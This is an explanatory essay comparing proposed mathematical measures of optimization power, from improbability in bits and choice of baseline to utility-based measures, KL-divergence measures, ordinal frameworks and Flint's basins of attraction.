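Someone discussing *Meaning and Agency* suggested counting whole histories instead of end states. We would take every course the system could follow, find how far each one rises in the preference ordering, and compare the suspected optimizer with the average. We wouldn't have to remove the agent, because its own history is only a tiny part of the average. If most histories rose just as far, the suspected optimizer would rightly not count as one. This avoids Demski's problem, but, as its proposer accepts, it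 still requires a baseline over histories, so we again have to decide how to weight them.

Alternatively, the baseline can be an observer's beliefs about what would happen without the agent. The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner thinks the room would have only a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for leaving it tidy. This baseline correctly gives the robot no credit for the laws of physics, since the owner expects them to hold with or without it. But an owner who gave "tidy" one chance in a million would credit the same robot with about 20 bits, and one who knew that a flatmate was about to clean up would credit it with almost none.

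Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people's own abilities shape what they expect. If people find a solution easily, they expect it to turn up anyway, so they credit it with few bits of optimization, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never have found it. He thought this partly explained why many people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress. They compared programs with solutions that any human finds obvious, and the programs fell short. A baseline of ordinary human competence helps in judging what would impress a human, but it isn't a neutral scale for measuring chimpanzees and machines.

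### Null agents and random actions

We can define the baseline by what would happen if a specified agent took the optimizer's place, rather than by what somebody believes. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls this reference agent a "measuring stick". It can be a *null agent*, which always takes an action that we interpret as doing nothing and so lets the environment run its default course. The reference agent and the environment together determine how likely each state is to follow any other. Given a distribution over initial states, we can then compute the baseline for every later moment.

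Suppose the room starts out tidy, a tidy room left alone becomes messy with probability 1/2 each day, and a messy one never tidies itself. With the null agent, the room is still tidy after t days with probability 1/2ᵗ. A robot that has kept it tidy for t days therefore scores t bits, or 11 bits after eleven days. The owner's 1/2048 could have come from this calculation. A reference agent lets two people check the number, and it explains why the same tidy room counts for more bits the longer it has been left to the robot.

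Doing nothing is not always a well-defined action, however. For a parked car it means staying put, but for a car on the motorway it might mean letting go of the wheel, in which case a driver scores bits just by staying in his lane. The score also depends on how capable the reference agent is. If a weak chess program would beat a certain opponent once in 1,024 games, a win counts as 10 bits relative to that program, but only 1 bit relative to a strong program that would win half the time.

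A fully predictable environment causes a different problem. If a null agent always produces the same result from the same starting state, any better result has a baseline probability of zero and scores infinitely many bits, while every other result scores zero bits. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests that the closest substitute for a probability here is how often each state occurs over a long run with the reference agent.

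Another baseline replaces the agent's output with noise. A commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* considers an AI in a box, connected to the world only by a network cable that carries a gigabit per second. Each second it can send any of 2^(10⁹) signals. We treat these as equally likely, and the resulting futures form the baseline. The commenter liked that this separates optimization power from physical power. A paralysed person has fewer options, but so does the baseline, so he can still score as well as before at choosing among those that remain. Another reader noticed that this works only if the injury is outside the brain, because a brain injury changes which signals the brain sends and so counts against the person.

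Altair had considered random output as the baseline and rejected it because many optimizers have no clear output, and treating all outputs as equally likely needs a justification. Random output can also be extremely destructive, so it is a poor stand-in for the status quo. A car with random controls jerks about and hits things, whereas a car with no driver stays still.

The commenter replied that if a forest fire has no identifiable output, perhaps it isn't useful to call it an optimizer. Natural selection fits better, since we can compare an evolved genome with random strings of DNA. He also thought it was appropriate to weight options equally, because choosing means putting them all on an equal footing before picking one. As for the damage, random text from an AI at a terminal would mostly be gibberish and have no effect. Random signals do harm only when they control something already built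 to have large effects, such as a bulldozer.

That last reply is a large concession, since the agents people most want to measure often do control such things. If nearly all random movements of the wheel would wreck a car, a driver scores many bits for an uneventful trip. That score may fairly measure how well he chose among his options, but it doesn't measure how much he improved on leaving the car in the garage.

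The score also depends on what counts as a single action. An agent that answers a question correctly by pressing one of two buttons gets 1 bit. If it has to type "yes" on a keyboard with 26 letters, it gets about 14 bits for the same answer, because random typing would produce the word once in 17,576 tries.

### A prior that favours simple programs

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* wanted scores relative to a class of search spaces, and another suggested using a *Solomonoff prior*, also known as a universal prior. This is the probability distribution over the outputs of a computer running a program made of random bits. A program of n bits has probability 1/2ⁿ, and an output's probability is the total for all the programs that produce it. Outputs that a short program can produce are therefore more probable than those that require a long one.

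This prior works in infinite spaces, and it fixes the printer example. "Print 0" is a short program whether the paper has room for ten digits or twenty, so the agent's score is small and roughly the same in both cases. The prior probably also reverses the odd result that ten million identical bits score higher than a pleasant song, since the song presumably needs a much longer program.

But no procedure can compute the universal prior exactly, and it depends on which computer runs the programs. Switching to another computer changes the score by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the output, but that amount can exceed a score of ten or twenty bits. The prior also doesn't predict what would happen without the agent. A room left alone gets messy, even though a perfectly ordered room has a shorter description and therefore a higher prior probability. The universal prior seems better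 suited to judging a choice of program than the state of a room.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has remarked that Yudkowsky's measure with a universal prior is essentially her own definition of goal-directed intelligence with no limit on computation, for a fixed utility function and prior. On this reading, an agent's score depends on how likely a randomly drawn program is to score at least as well as the agent on the utility function.

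Kosoy adds a correction for comparing agents with different goals. Suppose two agents use the same planning method, but the first contains a 10-bit description of its goal and the second contains a 500-bit description. A random program that matches the second agent would usually have to contain the longer description, so the second agent can score about 490 bits more without planning any better. The correction accounts for the length of the goal's description, which would remove this difference.

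### Whether the number describes the world

All these baselines depend on somebody's choices, and some also depend on somebody's beliefs. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that a concept as basic as optimization shouldn't depend on either. He compared the measure to an attempt to define atoms in which an observer tells whether there are atoms by checking how well the hypothesis "there is an atom" predicts what he sees. To find out which parts of the world are atoms, the observer replaces one part after another with random noise, and calls a part an atom if it is the smallest one whose loss reduces the probability of the hypothesis to zero. Baker doubted that anyone could develop an atomic theory from that.

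Altair replied that Yudkowsky had proposed a measure of optimization, not a definition. An object must have some length to exist, but nobody defines an object as "a thing that has length". On Altair's definition, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure how much optimization has occurred.

Another participant rejected the comparison with length, because length seems to be a property of the object, while a baseline seems to depend on who is measuring. They asked readers to imagine two adjacent buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the best possible world by the agent's preferences, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, yet if we count all states of the world equally, it scores the same in both places. And a person who is perfectly happy watching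 television at home gets the maximum score every evening.

Most of this is an objection to counting all states equally. With random actions as the baseline, each button has probability 1/2, so the best world is worth 1 bit and the taco 0 bits. If someone wandering for an hour would find a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, the taco is worth 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. The television viewer would have been on the sofa anyway, so he scores almost 0 bits.

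The objector anticipated this repair and thought it was circular. To know that tacos are rarer in the desert, one must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to show. The criticism is fair about difficulty. But how often tacos turn up without the agent is a separate fact from the agent's success in getting one, and people can often learn the first by counting.

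Altair hoped to avoid relying on beliefs by using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes a state exactly. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about it. He suggested that a system might objectively be undergoing optimization when the complexity of its state falls, though he was still working on the mathematics. But agents sometimes want disorder. A casino's shuffling machine reliably steers the deck toward arrangements with no short description, so this measure would count it as doing the opposite of optimizing.

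The tidying robot was part of a more direct reply to Baker. Its 11 bits measure the difference between the room with the robot and the room without it, however much the owner knows about the robot. One objection was that someone with complete information would see only one way for the world to go. The reply was that we can run a controlled experiment instead of imagining other worlds. We set up a messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without it.

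Other people can repeat such an experiment, so its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the robot, though it does depend on what "in the same way" means. Quantum effects aside, if the rooms matched atom for atom, every run without the robot would end identically, and the robot's score could only be zero or infinite. To get a figure like 11 bits, the experimenter has to use rooms that differ and decide which differences to allow.

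## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

If an experimenter tries the tidying robot in a hundred rooms, it will probably tidy some and fail in others. Its achievement is then a probability distribution over outcomes, and ranking the outcomes often isn't enough to determine which of two distributions is better.

### Why a ranking fails under uncertainty

Armstrong ran into this problem with his eight equally likely states. Suppose they have utilities from 0 to 7, and the agent has an even chance of reaching the best state, worth 7, or the fourth best, worth 4. Those states score 3 bits and 1 bit, for an average of 2. Reaching the second-best state, worth 6, with certainty also scores 2 bits.

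If the utility of the best state rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly better than the sure thing, but both still score 2 bits because the ranking of the states is the same. If the utility of the second-best state then rises to ten trillion minus one, the sure thing is worth almost twice as much as the gamble, and the scores still don't change.

Armstrong also considered two alternatives to averaging. The first uses the entropy of such a mixture, which is the average entropy of the two states plus one bit for the uncertainty about which one is actual. This rule would give the original gamble 3 bits, the same as certainty of the best state, which can't be right. The second treats every possible mixture as an outcome and spreads the baseline evenly over all of them. Certainty of the best state is then a single point among infinitely many mixtures, so it scores infinitely many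 bits. If we still average, an agent that almost always reaches the worst state but has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of reaching the best also scores infinitely many bits.

A commenter replied that averaging is the wrong rule here, and that a mixture's score should come from the share of mixtures with at least as high an expected utility. That rule removes the absurd result but requires a utility function. Armstrong was also uncomfortable with listing mixtures as separate outcomes, since a mixture is only supposed to express uncertainty about which outcome will happen.

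An agent can score more bits on average than another while achieving lower expected utility. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who looked for better measures in 2023, give an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One agent gets 3 for certain. Another has an even chance of 0 or 4, which is an expected utility of 2. The first agent scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, while the second scores the average of 0 and log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. Chance alone has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The first agent therefore does better than chance in expected utility but worse in average bits, and the second does the reverse.

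Altair complained in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* that a ranking ignores how much better or worse the other possible outcomes were. Suppose two agents reach outcomes of equal utility, each in the top tenth of its own baseline. The second agent's result looks less impressive if it could have reached outcomes a thousand times better, and more impressive if the outcomes below it were catastrophic. The ranking gives both agents the same score in either case.

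Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests a way to score gambles. If we know the agent's utility function and the likely consequences of its plans, we can measure how unlikely a random plan would be to have an expected utility at least as high as that of the agent's plan. This would put the certain 3 above the gamble. But it is still a ranking, of plans instead of outcomes, so a plan that barely beats the next best scores the same as one that is a thousand times better.

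### Measuring utility from a reference point

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include the sizes of the differences. Yudkowsky's formula asks what share of the baseline *probability* lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The new formula asks what share of the baseline *expected utility* comes from them. Utilities have no natural zero, so it counts them upward from the worst outcome, w:

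S(x) = Σ P(y) · (u(y) − u(w)), where the sum runs over every outcome y at least as good as x

OP(x) = −log₂( S(x) / S(w) )

S(w) covers all the outcomes, so the ratio is a share of the total. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change the score. If the outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, the best one accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits.

This measure was meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best, but it scores that outcome zero whether it is worth 3.99 or 0.01. The worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the second-worst outcome always has a share of 1 and a score of zero. With three outcomes, the second worst is also the second best.

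Using the worst outcome as the reference point also lets an impossible outcome affect the measurement, which it shouldn't. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, worth minus a million, that never happens with or without the agent. Every other outcome is now about a million units above the worst, so the differences between them barely matter. The best outcome's share falls from 4/7 to about 1/3, and its score rises to 1.58 bits, the same as under the plain ranking. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but its own formula brings the scores back to the ranking scores.

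The share would be undefined if we counted from the status quo, as one reader suggested, instead of from the worst outcome. Gains and losses relative to the baseline's expected utility always cancel, so the total would be zero.

Another reader proposed giving up bits altogether and dividing the improvement in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which measures how much utility normally varies. A commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* suggested something similar in 2012, with the standard deviation taken over the agent's options. In the three-outcome example, the standard deviation is 1.70, so the certain 3 scores 0.39 and the gamble scores −0.20. These scores agree with expected utility, and impossible outcomes don't affect them. But if the baseline is completely predictable, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined.

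### A rate of improvement

Altair's own attempt in 2012 measured optimization at an instant. He wanted it to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also thought that constant optimization should make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimizers naturally use their gains to become better at optimizing. If E is the expected utility at a given time, these two conditions led him to

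OP = (dE/dt) / |E|

An agent whose expected utility grows by 5% a year then has a constant optimization power of 0.05 per year.

The formula's result depends on where we set the zero point of utility. Going from the later flight to the booked one is a 25% improvement on one of the two scales for the airport trip and a 20% improvement on the other, and we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which figure is right. The formula also fails when E is zero.

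Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, at the point where an agent has no resources and so can't do anything. But an agent can have no resources and still have high utility, as when someone spends the last of his money on a ticket that is exactly what he wanted.

One commenter preferred plain dE/dt. He rejected the second condition because he thought expected utility should grow exponentially only when optimization power does. Using dE/dt simplifies the formula and removes its dependence on the zero point, but doubling all the utilities still doubles the score.

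### Utility as description length

Morse code uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q", because short codes for common letters make messages shorter on average. In the code that minimizes average message length for a given probability distribution, an outcome of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to describe. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, used this to connect utility with information. If a code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a finished house and long ones to worlds that contain only piles of lumber, then building the house shortens the description of the world in that code.

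Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a code. Give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility:

M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

The description of x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, an agent that minimizes the expected description length also maximizes expected utility.

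For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, Z is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The gamble between 0 and 4 takes 2.64 bits on average, exactly 1 bit more than the certain 3, which is also the difference in expected utility.

Wentworth splits the expected length into two parts:

expected length = H(A) + D(A‖M)

A is the distribution of outcomes that the agent produces, and H(A) is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe an outcome in the best code for A. The second part is the KL divergence from A to M. Both the certain 3 and the gamble have a divergence of 1.64 bits, but the gamble also has an entropy of 1 bit. When an agent can't change the entropy, maximizing expected utility therefore means making the world resemble M as closely as possible. Commenters noticed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston builds preferences into his theory of active inference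 in almost the same way. When the agent can change the entropy, it does best by making the best outcome certain rather than by matching M, which gives every outcome some probability.

A reader asked how this could work for utilities with no upper limit, since a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth answered that you can start with a limited world, say one with at most n paperclips, and let n grow. The length of every description then grows without limit, but the differences between lengths converge, and only the differences affect the agent's choices.

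The number of bits depends on the scale we chose for utility. Doubling the utilities from 0, 3 and 4 to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the certain middle outcome now beats the gamble by 2 bits. Wentworth himself points out that every positive scale factor gives a different code but leads to the same behaviour. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are just extra units of utility under another name. A commenter there suggested that the scale could be meaningful for real agents, which choose the best option only most of the time and are less reliable when the options are nearly equal. Their mistakes would then show how large a difference has to be before they act on it. When someone asked how to find this scale, nobody in the discussion had an answer.

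Wentworth also thinks of optimization as shrinking the set of possible worlds. A critic challenged this with the example of a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, where an agent dislikes a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. If the agent ensures a state it likes, the information needed to pick out the state falls only from 100 bits to 99.58, however terrible the other quarter may be. Wentworth agreed that this figure is correct, because the agent is aiming at a very large target. This is a good defence of measuring how small a target is, but that measure leaves out how much better the outcome is.

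### Seven requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel next asked which properties a measure based on utility should have. They wanted to do for optimization what Claude Shannon's theory did for information. The table lists their seven requirements, where P is the baseline, A and B are the distributions of outcomes that two actions lead to, and U(A) is the expected utility under A.

| Requirement | In symbols |
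|---|---|
| Continuity: small changes in the inputs make small changes in the score | OP(P, A, u) is continuous in P, A and u |
| Changing the size of the utility unit has no effect | OP(P, A, c·u) = OP(P, A, u) for c > 0 |
| Changing the zero point of utility has no effect | OP(P, A, u + c) = OP(P, A, u) |
| The score is zero when expected utility stays the same | OP(P, A, u) = 0 if U(A) = U(P) |
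| Strict monotonicity: higher expected utility means a higher score | OP(P, A, u) > OP(P, B, u) if U(A) > U(B) |
| Convex-linearity: a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores | OP(P, λA + (1−λ)B, u) = λ·OP(P, A, u) + (1−λ)·OP(P, B, u) |
| Interesting and not weird | none |

"Weird" refers to flaws like the effect of the impossible outcome. "Interesting" means the measure should lead to insights that would be hard to reach from utilities alone, so it can't just repeat expected utility.

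The ranking measure breaks three of the formal requirements. It jumps when one outcome's utility reaches another's, it can be positive when expected utility hasn't changed, and it scores the gamble above the certain 3. The share-of-utility measure breaks the same three. If we set aside baselines with an expected utility of zero, Altair's measure, adapted to compare two distributions, fails only because it depends on the zero point.

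A commenter questioned the requirements that tie the score to expected utility. Someone who wants to maximize his income may earn more from a menial job than from an armed robbery, but it seems odd to say that getting away with the robbery took less optimization. The reply was that we might want to credit only useful optimization, and that the value of what someone achieves is a rough sign of how many options he had. The disagreement is about whether the measure should track difficulty or benefit, and under the six formal requirements it tracks benefit.

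### Why the requirements lead back to expected utility

Together, the six formal requirements leave very little freedom. Start with convex-linearity. Every distribution is a mixture of certainties, so its score must be the average of the scores that its outcomes would get if they happened for certain. If v(x) is the score for getting x for certain, then

OP(P, A, u) = Σ A(x) · v(x)

By strict monotonicity, the average of v has to rank all distributions in the same order as expected utility. Suppose an outcome is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, as the later flight was. Its v must then lie 80% of the way from v(worst) to v(best). If it lay at 85%, say, v would put the outcome above a gamble with an 82% chance of the best, which has a higher expected utility. The same argument applies to every outcome, so v is just u with a different unit and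 zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit:

v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0

The score must be zero when the agent leaves the baseline as it was, so b = −a·U(P). Writing k for 1/a, we get

OP(P, A, u) = ( U(A) − U(P) ) / k

The unit k can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on what the agent does. Under the remaining requirements, k must double when all the utilities double, stay the same when we add a constant to them, and vary smoothly. Any formula with such a k meets all six requirements. For example, k can be the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes.

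The result has to exclude one case, an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Shrinking an ordinary agent's utilities toward zero doesn't change its score, because the unit of utility has no effect. But continuity would require the score to approach that of an indifferent agent, which is zero.

So every measure that meets the six requirements is an improvement in expected utility divided by a unit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider this fairly strong evidence that no such measure can be interesting. They don't call it a refutation, because a clever choice of k might still make the measure informative. "Interesting" also has no formal definition, so no one can prove that a measure isn't interesting.

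I think the evidence is stronger than this suggests for comparisons between actions. With the goal and baseline fixed, k is the same for every action, so if one action improves expected utility three times as much as another, every permitted measure gives it three times the score. The choice of k could matter only when we compare different goals or baselines. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that comparisons between goals make sense. He imagined two identical machines, one with an easy goal and one with an impossible goal. It is unclear whether a good measure should rate them equally because they are the same machine, or rate the first higher because it succeeds. The reply was that the first probably has more optimization power.

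MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also considered that the search for a measure of optimization may have been misguided, because utilities may already measure what we want to know. Shannon, by contrast, had something to discover, because probabilities don't directly measure how much information a message carries.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed a measure that drops convex-linearity. It starts from the amount by which an action disturbs the baseline, measured by KL divergence. The agent gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility:

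OP(P, A, u) = the minimum of D(P‖R) over all distributions R with U(R) ≥ U(A)

Any disturbance beyond that is wasted. If expected utility falls, the score is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring it back to the baseline's level. That disturbance is the minimum of D(A‖R) over all R with U(R) ≥ U(P).

This fixes the weakness of KL divergence in the airport example. Suppose the visitor cares only about reaching the airport. The friend who gets there nine times out of ten scores 2.38 bits. The driver who goes to the same wrong district nine times out of ten scores −0.12 bits, even though he departs from the baseline just as much.

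A coin shows how the measure grows. Suppose it is equally likely to land on either side, and the agent raises the probability of the good side to 0.9. With only two outcomes, the smallest sufficient disturbance is the one the agent made:

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

| Probability of the good side | Garrabrant's measure, D(P‖R) | The same with D(R‖P) | Average bits from the ranking |
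|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

At certainty the score becomes infinite, because the baseline gives the bad side a probability of 1/2 and the agent has ruled it out. Putting a coin down with the good side up would therefore count as infinite optimization. If nothing in the real world is perfectly certain, the score stays finite but depends mostly on the remaining chance of failure, which is hard to measure. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives 1 bit at certainty, the same as the ranking measure, but it also gives an infinite score for any improvement that requires an outcome the baseline rules out.

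The table also shows that the measure is not convex-linear. Suppose an agent does nothing half the time and raises the probability of the good side to 0.9 the other half, so that the overall probability is 0.7. The average of the two scores is 0.37 bits, but the mixture scores only 0.13. The measure is analogous to Shannon's entropy, but it can't be calculated by averaging the bits assigned to each outcome, as entropy can by averaging the information in each message.

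MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that the measure meets the other five formal requirements, but this is true only for gains, not for losses. For example, if outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 have baseline probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the baseline expected utility is 1.1. An action that makes the middle outcome certain has an expected utility of 1 and scores −0.15 bits. An action that changes the probabilities to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 has a lower expected utility, 0.95, but a higher score, about −0.025 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also mention scoring a loss by the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would do at least as badly, which puts the two actions in the right order.

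For gains, Garrabrant's measure depends on the action only through its expected utility, so it ranks successful actions exactly as expected utility does. But its scale doesn't depend on the unit of utility, and on that scale each further step toward the best outcome takes more optimization than the last.

### Sequences of acts

Agents usually act more than once, and it would be convenient if the scores for successive acts added up. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggested this as a direction for further work. If one act changes the distribution from P₁ to P₂ and the next changes it from P₂ to P₃, we might require

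OP(P₁, P₃, u) = OP(P₁, P₂, u) + OP(P₂, P₃, u)

The plain improvement in expected utility passes this test as long as its unit k doesn't depend on the baseline. Garrabrant's measure fails it. Raising the good side of the coin from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.74 bits, and raising it from there to 0.99 scores another 0.21, for a total of 0.95, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 in one act scores 2.33.

His scores also don't add up across separate tasks. Suppose there are two fair coins, utility is the number that land on the good side, and the agent raises both probabilities to 0.9. The coins total 1.47 bits when scored separately but only 1.25 when scored jointly, because the distribution that reaches the same expected utility with the least KL divergence makes the coins tend to match. With the KL divergence reversed, the total is 1.06 bits either way.

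Ortega and colleagues (2015) start from this reversed order in related work on decision-making. They study agents that trade expected utility against the KL divergence from a default way of choosing, and they extend the approach from single choices to sequences. KL divergence suits sequences because the divergence between two distributions over whole histories equals the divergence at the first step plus the average divergence at each later step. The classical rules of planning for the environment's average behaviour and planning for its worst behaviour are limiting cases of the approach. But Ortega and colleagues use the divergence to measure how much effort a decision takes, rather than how much credit the agent deserves for the result.

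Altair measures optimization over a sequence of states without using utilities. He calls an outcome's bits under the ranking formula its *absolute* optimization, and the difference in bits between two moments the *relative* optimization. Moving from the fourth best of eight equally likely states (1 bit) to the best (3 bits) therefore counts as 2 bits, however many steps it takes. Some systems would move up or down the ordering anyway, and for these Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* adds a "counterfactual" version. Dovetail, Altair's research group, now uses "optimization power" for the amount of optimization per unit of time.

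### Whether optimization needs utilities

All of Altair's later measures use only an ordering. His *Draft introduction to optimization* accepts that there is then no fact about how bad a state is, only whether it is better or worse than another, and says the analysis doesn't need more. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he distinguishes optimization, which is only movement up an ordering, from agency. Natural selection optimizes by producing mutations, some of which die out, without having to weigh one gamble against another.

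An agent can foresee that its actions have uncertain results. Altair imagines five states ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose well between them, the agent needs to know how much better E is than D. So on Altair's view, agents need utilities even though a theory of optimization doesn't.

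Others in the discussion weren't convinced that the line falls there. One person suggested that if a ball rolling downhill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, we could weight the holes to reflect this, even though the ball isn't an agent. The same person saw that it would be circular to derive the weights from the ball's behaviour and then use them to measure how well it optimizes. An ordering has a similar problem. Altair concedes, in a comment on *Introduction to optimization*, that one can take whatever path a system followed, declare it to be the ordering, and call the system a strong optimizer. He considers this a solved problem. Hanson had raised the same worry about coin flips, and Yudkowsky answered that a stated preference should shorten the description of what happens. This answer works for orderings as well as for utilities.

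Mateusz Bagiński argues in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* that an ordering isn't enough even to measure optimization. Most real environments are uncertain, so we have to compare distributions. An ordering is enough for this in easy cases. If, for every level, one agent is at least as likely as another to reach that level or better, it has done at least as well whatever the utilities are. We can't compare Altair's two actions this way, because the first is more likely to reach D or better and the second is more likely to reach E.

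An ordering of states is hard to apply over a period of time, even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose one robot keeps a room moderately tidy all week, and another lets it become filthy and then makes it spotless on Sunday. We can't average the ranks over the week, because ranks aren't quantities. We could number the states from worst to best and average the numbers, but Bagiński calls this an unjustified hack. With an ordering alone, we can only pick out something like the worst, best or median state of the week. The worst and the median favour the first robot, while the best favours the second. We could instead require that the room never get worse, but that would rule out emptying a cupboard onto the floor to sort it.

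In a footnote, Bagiński includes Altair's reply that only the final state matters. If an agent values having had a tidy room on Wednesday, its memory of Wednesday is part of the final state. This works if the state includes the agent's mind, but Bagiński had separated the agent from its environment, so the memory isn't in the state we are ranking.

We could also convert the ordering into bits, which we can average and add up over time. Bagiński points out that the best agent is then the one with the highest expected total reward, where the reward is measured in bits. This turns the ordering into numerical values, and he doubts that it was worth starting with an ordering alone.

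This seems to me the strongest objection, because the baseline then determines which risks are worth taking. When the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 were equally likely under the baseline, the gamble scored higher than the certain 3. If the baseline instead gives the worst outcome a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, the certain 3 scores 2.32 bits and the gamble 1.66. The order reverses even though the agent's preferences, its options and their results haven't changed.

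Altair can avoid this by comparing single final states in deterministic systems. He says he has kept to deterministic systems so far. Bagiński suggests looking for conditions under which an ordering of states gives at least an approximate ordering of whole histories, an idea he credits to Altair. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* still starts from the ordering and treats a person's values as one kind of order.

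## Optimization as robustness, and finding the part that does the steering

Every measure so far needs a baseline, and most also need the agent's preferences. *The ground of optimization* (2020), by the AI alignment writer Alex Flint, uses neither. It looks at what a system does when something disturbs it.

### Basins, targets and disturbances

Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target set*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes whatever does the optimizing, so if builders are putting up a house, the system is the builders together with the house.

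One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2:

new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

If the first estimate is 1, the next is 1.004, and the estimates climb until they settle at 1.41421. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites the estimate with 3, the next estimate is 2.916, and the estimates fall back to 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a central variable, but this one only takes a different number of steps.

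The formula gives a smaller basin than Flint describes when he says that any number will do as the first estimate. Every positive estimate up to about 15.8 leads to √2, and the matching negative estimates lead to −√2. An estimate of exactly 0 never changes, and beyond about 22.4 each correction overshoots by more than the last. The definition still holds, because Flint expects every basin to have a limit.

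A team of builders in a sealed chamber, with food, materials and a blueprint, behaves in much the same way. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it in the morning. A disturbance that killed the builders would push the system out of its basin. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. The universe as a whole doesn't qualify because its target set is hardly smaller than its basin, as with gas spreading through a room.

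One reader objected that some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible would always prefer to go faster, so no speed fully achieves the goal. The reader suggested defining optimizing systems by an increase in utility instead. Flint notes the same problem with a person trying to make money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. He treats the target in that case as a continuous gradient.

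### The ball and the robot

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system on this definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. A barrier across the slope would stop it, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. The ball and robot together have the same target as the ball alone, but they reach it despite many more kinds of disturbance. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, with the lone ball near the weak end.

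He calls this property *robustness*. It covers both the number of ways one can disturb the system and how large a disturbance it can absorb. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, since cutting a wire or changing one bit of code can disable the robot, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling.

*Duality* is the extent to which we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate. A tree also optimizes, in that it grows toward its full size from many starting points and can regrow from a stump, but it isn't easy to divide this way. Its DNA is hard to single out as the part that optimizes, because every cell has a copy and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

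*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball to the top of the valley, but no comparable change would make a ball rolling by itself end up somewhere else. To make a tree grow leaves of another shape, one would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once.

Measuring improbability in bits can give very different results from measuring robustness, because the bits depend only on where things end up. Someone who opens a combination lock with a lucky first guess scores many bits, but nothing would have corrected a wrong guess. On a day when no barrier appears, the ball would have reached the bottom without the robot, so the robot scores zero bits even though it has made the system far more robust.

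A critical review of Flint's essay points out that the words "despite disturbances" add nothing to the definition. A system inside its basin heads for the target by definition, so it will still do so after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. Robustness then depends only on the size and shape of the basin. Mathematicians already call such a target set an *attractor*, as Flint acknowledges.

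### Whether a rolling ball should count

Dovetail accepts a definition of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill, though many people think such a definition has gone wrong. On its wiki page *Defining optimization*, the group says it tends to count attractors as optimizers but is mainly interested in a narrower class, agents.

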